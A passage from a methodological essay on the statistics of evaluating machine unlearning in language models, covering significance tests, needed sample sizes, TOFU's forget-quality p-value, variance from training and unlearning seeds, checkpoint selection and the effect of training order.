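When Bayazit and colleagues fine-tuned only the answer layer, accuracy fell far more than chance would explain. The falls with the other two kinds of fine-tuning were each about one standard error, and random masks moved the score by nearly as much, up to 3.2 points in either direction. They describe a consistent, significant drop that averages 7.3 points, but two thirds of that average comes from fine-tuning the answer layer alone. When they trained all the weights, accuracy also fell more on the other 858 questions than on the 363 whose facts the mask was meant to suppress.

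A paired test might change the verdict on those two. It ignores the questions that both models get right or both get wrong. If b questions went from right to wrong and c from wrong to right, then

SE(paired) = (1/n) √[ b + c − (b − c)²/n ].

The fall under LoRA is about 14 questions. If 27 went from right to wrong and 13 from wrong to right, the standard error is 1.7 points and the fall is significant at the 5% level. If the counts were 67 and 53, the net fall would be the same but the standard error would be 3.0 points. For one pair of models, the fall is significant only if one model is right and the other wrong on about 51 questions or fewer.

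The group did not report these counts, but Wang gives a rule of thumb. Across many benchmarks and pairs of models, the paired standard error of a difference is close to the standard error of one model's own score. Here that standard error is 2.6 points, so neither fall would be significant. Two versions of the same model may agree more often than the pairs on which the rule is based, so the real standard error could be smaller.

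Each score is already an average over three random seeds, but this removes only part of the error. For K runs on the same n questions, Miller splits the variance of the average score into

[ Var(x) + E(σ²)/K ] / n,

where x is a question's expected score and σ² is how much its score varies from run to run. More runs shrink only the second term. The first comes from the choice of questions, and every run uses the same ones. In an example where question difficulty is spread evenly from 0 to 1, Miller shows that even unlimited runs would remove only two thirds of the variance. That would reduce the 3.7 points to 2.1, and a fall would still have to exceed 4.2 points to be significant in an unpaired test.

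Testing other facts might also give a quite different average log probability. Repeating the measurement with the same facts and model doesn't reveal this variation, because the tester reads the gold token's probability directly, without sampling answers, and gets the same number each time.

### How many facts a test needs

Miller's formula for the number of independent questions is

n = (z(α/2) + z(β))² · Var(d) / δ²,

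where δ is the average difference that the tester wants to detect and Var(d) is the variance of the differences between individual questions. For a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, the squared term is 7.85.

Wang's rule implies a variance of about 0.25 for the 363 questions. The set could then reliably detect a fall of 7.4 points or more, and detecting a fall of 4 points would take about 1,230 questions. For log probability, suppose again that losses have a standard deviation of 2 nats. Detecting an average loss of 0.5 nats then takes 126 facts. With 12 facts, the smallest average loss the test would reliably detect is 1.6 nats, which makes the answers about five times less likely.

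These figures are optimistic if the facts are related, in which case the calculation needs a clustered variance. *evalci* (2026), a software library for such calculations, cites work by Card and colleagues, who found that standard test sets in language research are too small for many of the effects that papers report as significant.

### Why a small set passes more easily

In all these examples, testing only a few facts makes it harder to show that a removal had any effect. However, it also makes a removal more likely to count as successful when success means no detectable difference from a model that never learned the facts.

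Forget quality, the p-value of a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, works this way. With n truth ratios from one model and m from the other, Maini and colleagues reject the hypothesis that the two distributions are the same if the largest gap D between them satisfies

D > √[ −ln(α/2)/2 ] · √[ (n + m)/(nm) ].

At the 5% level, the threshold for two samples of equal size n is 1.36·√(2/n). The table gives this threshold for TOFU's target sets of 2, 10 and 20 authors.

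| Share of TOFU removed | Questions | Gap needed to reject at 5% | p-value for a gap of 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 40 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| 5% | 200 | 0.14 | 0.0007 |
| 10% | 400 | 0.10 | 0.0000002 |

A model with a gap of 0.20 passes easily on the smallest set and fails clearly on the largest. Yet Maini and colleagues take a high p-value to indicate strong forgetting, and *Negative Preference Optimization* (2024) treats any value above 0.05 as evidence of meaningful forgetting. *DP2Unlearning* (2025) defends the 0.05 threshold by citing a data set of 4,000 instances. All of TOFU contains 4,000 instances, but forget quality uses only the questions in the target set.

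Turani, Parraga and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection*, rotate a model's internal activations whenever a question resembles the target material. On a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, forget quality was 0.77 for the 1% set (40 questions) and 0.0014 for the 5% set (200 questions). These values correspond to gaps of about 0.15 and 0.19. With 40 questions, a gap of 0.19 would have given a forget quality of about 0.47, so most of the apparent drop comes from testing more questions. They also state that the content stays in the model's parameters, so a score of 0.77 can't mean that the facts are gone.

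The score can also fall substantially when the underlying gap barely changes. *Nullify* (2026) reports scores of 0.96 for the 5% set and 0.58 for the 10% set, with gaps of about 0.050 and 0.055.

*CLEAR* (2024) found that the p-value sometimes misrepresents the difference between two distributions, and replaced it with a distance, D. This is an improvement, but the sample size still needs to be reported because D depends on it. Even if two models were identical, D would average about 0.19 with 40 independent ratios from each and 0.06 with 400.

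The ratios are not independent, however, because both models answer the same questions. If the wrong answers to a question sound natural, its ratio tends to be high in both models, which keeps the two distributions close and the p-value high. Results from Maini and colleagues suggest that this happens. They compared models trained on 90%, 95% and 99% of TOFU, two at a time, on questions that both had seen or that neither had. If the models were alike and the samples independent, the p-values should be spread evenly between 0 and 1, but all six were between 0.77 and 0.99. This is weak evidence, because the six comparisons reuse the same three models.

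Testing more facts does not solve the problem, because a sensitive enough test rejects every model. *Regularized f-Divergence Kernel Tests* (2026) describes a test that detects a difference even between two models retrained without the target data, if they were trained with different batch sizes or one was trained for half as many steps. The paper instead proposes testing whether the unlearned model is closer to the retrained model than to the original. This is more reasonable, but the starting assumption is that unlearning worked, so a model is still more likely to pass when the sample is small.

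An equivalence test presumes that two models differ meaningfully until the data show otherwise. The tester chooses a margin δ, the largest difference that would not matter. The unlearned model passes only if the 90% interval for its average difference from the never-learned model lies entirely between −δ and +δ, which amounts to two one-sided tests at the 5% level. *Probing Stylistic Appropriation using Large Language Models* (2026) applied such tests to unlearned models, with a margin of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. None of the comparisons passed, not even one with averages of 1.0 and 0.979. The samples were small, and a failed equivalence test means only that the data did not establish equivalence, although the paper concludes that equivalence is "rejected".

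For log probability, suppose the margin is 0.5 nats and the difference between the two models varies from fact to fact with a standard deviation of 2 nats. If the models truly have the same average, the test needs about 137 facts to have an 80% chance of showing that their averages differ by less than the margin. With 12 facts, the interval would be about 2.1 nats wide, too wide to fit between −0.5 and 0.5, so no removal would pass.

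The size of the margin needs a justification. *Gradient Concentration, Not Weight Saliency, Explains Representation-Level Class Unlearning* (2026), a study of image classifiers, set it at 3 to 4 percentage points, which is about how much its results varied between random seeds.

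## How random seeds change the result

Most removal procedures involve some randomness, so a single run may be unusual even if the tester scores many facts. Bayazit and colleagues trained two masks to suppress the facts around "communication" in GPT-2 medium, using a different random seed for each. One mask raised the perplexity of those facts by 282.3, from 65.2, and the other lowered it by 2.5. The published average, an increase of 139.9, is far from both results. In log probability, the facts lost 1.7 nats in the first run and gained 0.04 in the second.

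### Three runs on the same facts

On GPT-2 small, the group trained three masks for each target set and published the mean, minimum and maximum of each score. The middle score can be calculated as three times the mean, minus the minimum and maximum. The table gives all three scores for the 13 facts around "change", which started with a perplexity of 109.7.

| Run | Perplexity difference | Nats lost | Rank change |
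|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest | 38.7 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Middle (calculated) | 257.3 | 1.2 | 7.1 |
| Strongest | 1,405.6 | 2.6 | 409.8 |
| Mean | 567.2 | 1.4 | 139.1 |

The perplexity difference and the value in nats in each row come from the same run, because either one determines the other. The rank change in that row may come from a different run, since the group reports each score's range separately.

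In the weakest run, the gold tokens lost about a quarter of their probability, and their rank barely changed. Random masks of the same size raised the perplexity of these facts by 25.7 to 43.3, so a tester with only this run would conclude that the learned mask suppressed the facts no better than a random one. The learned mask was still more selective, because the random masks also raised perplexity on the control facts, by 24.2 on average, while the learned masks barely changed it. The strongest run cut the gold tokens' probability to about a fourteenth of its original value and looks like a success on all three measures.

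The scores differ most in the middle run, where the gold tokens lost 70% of their probability but probably fell only about seven places in rank. The mean rank change of 139.1 comes almost entirely from one other run.

The choice of score also affects how unreliable the procedure seems. The strongest run's effect is 9 times the weakest's in log probability (nats), 36 times in perplexity difference and about 1,000 times in rank change. On the "swimming" facts, log probability fell by 0.4 to 0.5 nats in every run, while the rank change ranged from 34.5 to 685.6. The large average rank change for that set is therefore a poor measure of how much a typical run removed.

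A single run can distort comparisons between models too. On GPT-2 large, one of the six runs (three target sets with two seeds each) accounted for 68% of the total increase in perplexity. Converting each run to nats before averaging lowers the model's estimated loss from 3.7 to about 3.3 nats, compared with 2.0 for GPT-2 XL.

### Different masks for the same facts

The masks also varied between seeds. For three target sets on GPT-2 small, Bayazit and colleagues compared masks trained with three different seeds. Of the weights switched off in at least one mask, only about 3.7% were switched off in all three. This is still far more than chance would give, since each mask covered about 1.2% of the available weights and three independent masks of that size would share almost nothing. But masks trained with the same seed for three different sets of facts overlapped almost as much, at 3.6%. The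 shared weights may therefore have more to do with prompts of this form than with any particular facts.

Switching off only the weights that all three seeds chose raised perplexity on the target facts by 7.9, compared with an average of 379.1 for the mask from a single seed. Combining the masks, so that every weight chosen by any seed was switched off, raised it by 1,984.4. Evidently, each single mask missed some weights that supported the correct answers. Part of the extra effect is general damage, because the combined mask also raised perplexity on the control facts by 44.9, about as much as a random mask of that size would.

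Several largely different sets of weights can have the same effect on the output, so a mask that suppresses a fact does not show where the model stores it.

### Choosing a checkpoint by the reported score

Each training run produced many checkpoints, or saved versions of the mask, and the group chose one by how much it changed perplexity. In the strictest round, a checkpoint had to raise perplexity by more than 35 on the target facts, less than 5 on the control facts and less than 1 on ordinary text. If none qualified, the group tried up to three more rounds, which raised the limits to as much as 15 on the control facts and 4 on ordinary text, and the minimum on the target facts to 50. If all four rounds failed, the group took the last checkpoint.

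The quantities used to select checkpoints are also reported as results. The learned weight masks seem to have little effect on the control facts partly because the selection rule favoured checkpoints that did. The random masks were not selected this way. This makes small differences between learned and random masks hard to interpret, but it cannot explain the large gap between them on the target facts.

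In a preliminary test on GPT-2 small, about 104 checkpoints per run qualified, and the published rule does not specify how the group chose among them. If the loss varied independently between checkpoints with a standard deviation of 0.3 nats, the best of 100 would look about 0.75 nats better than the average one. Neighbouring checkpoints resemble each other, so the real advantage would be smaller.

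The rule also makes weight and neuron masks harder to compare. On five of the ten target sets, every neuron mask damaged ordinary text more than even the loosest round allowed, so the reported mask was the last one. This is evidence that neuron masking is less selective, but the size of the difference is partly due to comparing weight masks that the rule selected with neuron masks that it did not.

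The GPT-2 medium run with a perplexity difference of −2.5 was below the minimum in every round, so its mask must also have come from the last checkpoint. The group deserves credit for including this failed run in the average, because dropping it would have doubled the reported effect.

### Training seeds and unlearning seeds

All the masks for a given size of GPT-2 started from the same released model. Their seeds were unlearning seeds, which fix the random choices in the removal procedure. A training seed fixes the random choices in training the original model, such as its starting weights and the order of its data. *On the Importance of Multiple Training Seeds for Evaluating Machine Unlearning* (Lanyon, Finke and colleagues, 2025) shows why adding seeds of one kind cannot replace seeds of the other kind.

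Suppose a tester trains I models with different training seeds and runs the removal J times on each, with a new unlearning seed every time. The variance of a single result has two parts:

σ²(overall) = σ²(train) + σ²(unlearn).

Here σ²(train) is the variance between trained models after averaging over unlearning seeds, and σ²(unlearn) is the average variance between removals from the same trained model. The intraclass correlation, ICC, is the share of the variance that comes from training:

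ICC = σ²(train) / σ²(overall).

The average of all I × J results then has the variance

var = (σ²(overall) / I) · (ICC + (1 − ICC)/J).

Both parts are divided by I, but only the part that comes from unlearning is also divided by J, because all J removals start from the same trained model and share whatever was unusual about it.

If the training seed accounts for 80% of the variance between runs (an ICC of 0.8), averaging over ten unlearning seeds on one trained model leaves 0.8 + 0.2/10 = 0.82 of the variance of a single run. Even unlimited unlearning seeds would leave 0.80. Averaging over five training seeds with one unlearning run each leaves 1/5 = 0.20, with half as many unlearning runs. If the ICC were 0.2, the ten-run design would leave 0.28 and the five-run design 0.20, so training more models would help much less.

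Training usually costs more than removal, which can make several removals per model worthwhile. For a fixed budget, Lanyon and colleagues derive the best number as

J = √[ ((1 − ICC)/ICC) · (cost of training / cost of removal and scoring) ], rounded up.

With an ICC of 0.8 and training 36 times as expensive as a removal, this gives three removals per trained model.

### Seventy-five trained models

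The group estimated both parts of the variance on image classifiers, which take little compute to train repeatedly. They trained a small network, ResNet-18, from scratch with 75 training seeds, then ran each removal on every trained network with ten unlearning seeds, for a total of 750 runs per class to be forgotten. The target was either a whole class of images or one type of image within a broader class. The table shows the variance of accuracy on the forgotten images, in squared percentage points.

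| Method | Whole class: training | Whole class: unlearning | Subclass: training | Subclass: unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSD, which shrinks weights important to the target | 455.2 | 0 | 295.1 | 0 |
| UNSIR, which trains on artificial noise | 38.6 | 22.9 | 32.2 | 27.7 |
| Bad Teacher, which imitates an untrained model | 2.2 | 1.7 | 7.6 | 12.0 |
| Random Labels, which teaches wrong labels | 0.0 | 0.0 | 7.2 | 43.4 |

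SSD is deterministic, so it gives the same result every time it starts from the same model, and researchers had therefore often run it only once. But when the starting model was trained with different seeds, accuracy on a forgotten class after SSD had a standard deviation of about 21 percentage points.

That figure may overstate the problem, because Lanyon and colleagues corrected an error in the original SSD code but kept settings chosen for the uncorrected version, where the training variance for whole classes was only 0.1. Retuning the corrected version might have made it much steadier.

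For Random Labels on subclasses, unlearning seeds mattered about six times as much as training seeds, and they also mattered more for Bad Teacher. Training seeds therefore don't dominate for every method. The formula still holds for these methods. For Bad Teacher on subclasses, the ICC was about 0.39, so repeating the unlearning on one trained model, however many times, would still leave about 39% of the variance.

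Precise estimates can need many runs. The group calculated how many it would take to get a 95% interval two percentage points wide for accuracy on a forgotten class. UNSIR would need an average of 184 training seeds with three removals each, and Bad Teacher would need 12 seeds with four removals each.

### Five trained models on TOFU

In a smaller experiment, Lanyon and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on TOFU with five seeds, then ran each unlearning method once per model on TOFU's smallest target set. For gradient ascent and some other methods, both general usefulness and forget quality varied widely between seeds, with scores covering nearly the whole possible range.

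The forget quality results are weaker evidence than they look, because these p-values would vary widely even if every unlearned model matched the reference. The variation in general usefulness does not have this problem. But with only one unlearning run per trained model, the experiment measures the overall variance and cannot show how much came from training. It therefore supports running more seeds, but does not show whether language models need more training seeds or more unlearning seeds.

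### What one pretrained model cannot show

An experiment on GPT-2 small has a single training seed, because OpenAI released one model of that size. In the formula, I is therefore 1, and adding masks cannot reduce the variance below σ²(train). The experiment also cannot estimate σ²(train), so a small spread between masks does not show how the procedure would work on another model trained in the same way.

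Some conclusions do not require testing models trained with different seeds. A company that deletes a record from one deployed model needs to test only that model. Showing that a masking procedure usually works on GPT-2 small requires running it with several unlearning seeds, but only on that one trained model.

Broad claims require testing models trained with different seeds. Examples are the claims that one method generally beats another, or that language models store facts in small, separable groups of weights. If researchers test only one released model, it could be unusual in how it stores facts or responds to a method. Testing GPT-2 medium, large and XL helps a little, but these models also differ in size, so a different result could come from either the size or the seed.

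Researchers can get some training-seed variation with little compute by teaching a pretrained model invented facts. Training the small Llama model on TOFU took Lanyon and colleagues about ten minutes. But this varies only the fine-tuning, because all the models share the same pretraining. The reference model, which never learned the facts, also needs to be trained with several seeds. Otherwise a tester cannot distinguish leftover knowledge from an ordinary difference between two models that never had the facts.

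### The order of training

Training history can affect the result even when the data are identical. In *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, Yu, He and colleagues (2025) studied unlearning methods that use only the target data, such as gradient ascent, on models trained in stages.

Their proof concerns linear regression with more parameters than data points. Two models learn the same two datasets in opposite orders and end with slightly different weights. Let X be the matrix of k target inputs, y the correct outputs and η the step size. Gradient ascent on the squared error changes the weights θ by (2η/k)·Xᵀ(Xθ − y) at each step. Subtracting one model's update from the other's cancels y and gives

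After t steps, the difference between the models' weights is Δ(t) = (I + (2η/k)·XᵀX)^t · Δ(0), where I is the identity matrix.

Each step multiplies the difference between the two models by a factor greater than one along the directions that the target data cover. If the factor is 1.1, the difference is 117 times as large after fifty steps. Eventually the two models' predictions are too far apart for both to match a single retrained model.

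The proof assumes that both models should match the same reference model. The theorem does not rule out each model matching its own reference, retrained in the same order as that model but without the target data. But checking this requires the training order, which users of a released model often don't know.

The experiments used five models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. Each was trained in four stages: general instructions, TOFU, mathematics and refusals of unsafe requests. Yu and colleagues varied only the position of the refusal stage, then tried to make the models unlearn the refusals. The table shows how far gradient ascent lowered the average log probability of a set of refusal phrases.

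| Model | Refusals learned first | Second | Third | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 7.9 | 5.3 | 6.3 | 0.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 14.9 | 7.2 | 8.2 | 2.9 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 5.3 | 10.1 | 8.1 | 0.5 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.1 | 1.4 | 2.7 | −0.9 |

Unlearning was least effective when the model had learned the refusals last, in 13 of the 15 combinations of model and unlearning method. A benchmark that teaches invented facts and immediately removes them also targets what the model learned last, so its results may not carry over to facts learned earlier. However, refusing is a behaviour, and facts may respond differently.

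Training order also affected whether unlearning extended to other wordings. In a separate test, Llama-3.2-3B learned a refusal and two phrasings of a compliant answer, in all six possible orders. Gradient ascent then targeted one of the compliant phrasings. The log probability of that phrasing fell in every case, but that of the other compliant phrasing fell only in the two orders that began with the targeted phrasing.

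Most of these comparisons used one model per order, so seeds could account for some of the differences. Yu and colleagues repeated the refusal experiment on Qwen2.5-1.5B with four seeds, and the 95% intervals for the log likelihood of the refusals were narrow over the first few steps of unlearning. The intervals may widen later, because in the linear model gradient ascent amplifies any initial difference between two models, including one caused by a seed.

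### What three seeds can show

Seeds do not always make much difference. Garber and Tirer (2026), in *Enhanced Masked Diffusion Unlearning*, tested an unlearning method for language models that fill in hidden tokens. They repeated the unlearning with two extra seeds on each of two models, LLaDA-8B and Dream-7B, and the scores varied little on both TOFU and a benchmark about real people. With every seed, their method scored clearly better than the main rival method, which they ran with only one seed.

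Part of this stability may come from the scale. On TOFU, the unlearned LLaDA model gave no answer to 72% of the target questions, and the Dream model gave none to 99%. The average overlap with the reference answers, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.030 for LLaDA and 0.000 for Dream. Scores this close to zero have little room to vary. Halving an answer probability from 0.008 to 0.004 would also look negligible on this scale. The small spread on the facts to be kept is stronger evidence of stability, because those scores were far from both 0 and 1.

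Each model's runs all started from the same fine-tuned version, so the experiment tested only the effect of unlearning seeds. It does not contradict the finding that training seeds can matter.

Three runs can show that a large advantage did not depend on one lucky seed, but they often miss occasional failures. If a removal fails in 20% of runs, three runs will all succeed 51% of the time. It takes 14 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure.

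Three runs also give a very imprecise estimate of the spread. If the results are normally distributed, the 95% interval for the true standard deviation runs from about half the measured value to six times that value. On the "change" facts, log probability fell in all three runs, by an average of 1.4 nats. The usual 95% interval for the mean drop runs from −1.5 to 4.3 nats, so the procedure's average effect is still very uncertain.

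### Reporting the runs

The simplest improvement is to publish every run, with all its scores in one row. If a paper gives only the minimum and maximum of each score, readers can't tell whether the run with the largest loss in log probability also had the largest rank change. Publishing the seeds doesn't replace publishing the results, because some calculations on graphics cards vary slightly even with a fixed seed.

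The spread is easier to interpret in nats than in perplexity. For the "change" facts, perplexity rose by an average of 567, with a standard deviation of 734. No run lowered perplexity, although those two figures make a fall look quite likely. The loss in log probability was 1.4 ± 1.2 nats, which means that a typical run multiplied perplexity by about 4, whereas the average perplexity difference implies a factor of about 6.

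Researchers should also fix the rule for choosing a checkpoint before they see the results and apply it to every method they compare. They can choose the checkpoint using one set of wordings and control facts, then report scores on another. They should report how many runs had no qualifying checkpoint and include those runs in the average.

Finally, every run should score the same facts, so that variation between facts and variation between runs can be separated. For n facts and S runs, the variance of the average loss is

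σ²(fact)/n + σ²(run)/S + σ²(fact × run)/(nS),

where the last term covers facts that respond differently in different runs. Suppose the three standard deviations are 2, 1 and 1 nats. The following designs all take 360 measurements.

| Facts | Runs | Standard error (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 120 | 3 | 0.61 |
| 36 | 10 | 0.46 |
| 12 | 30 | 0.61 |

A study needs both enough facts and enough runs, because more of one cannot make up for too few of the other. Bayazit and colleagues already scored the same 13 "change" facts in all three runs. Publishing the 39 individual losses, one per fact per run, would show whether the strongest run suppressed all 13 facts or only a few.
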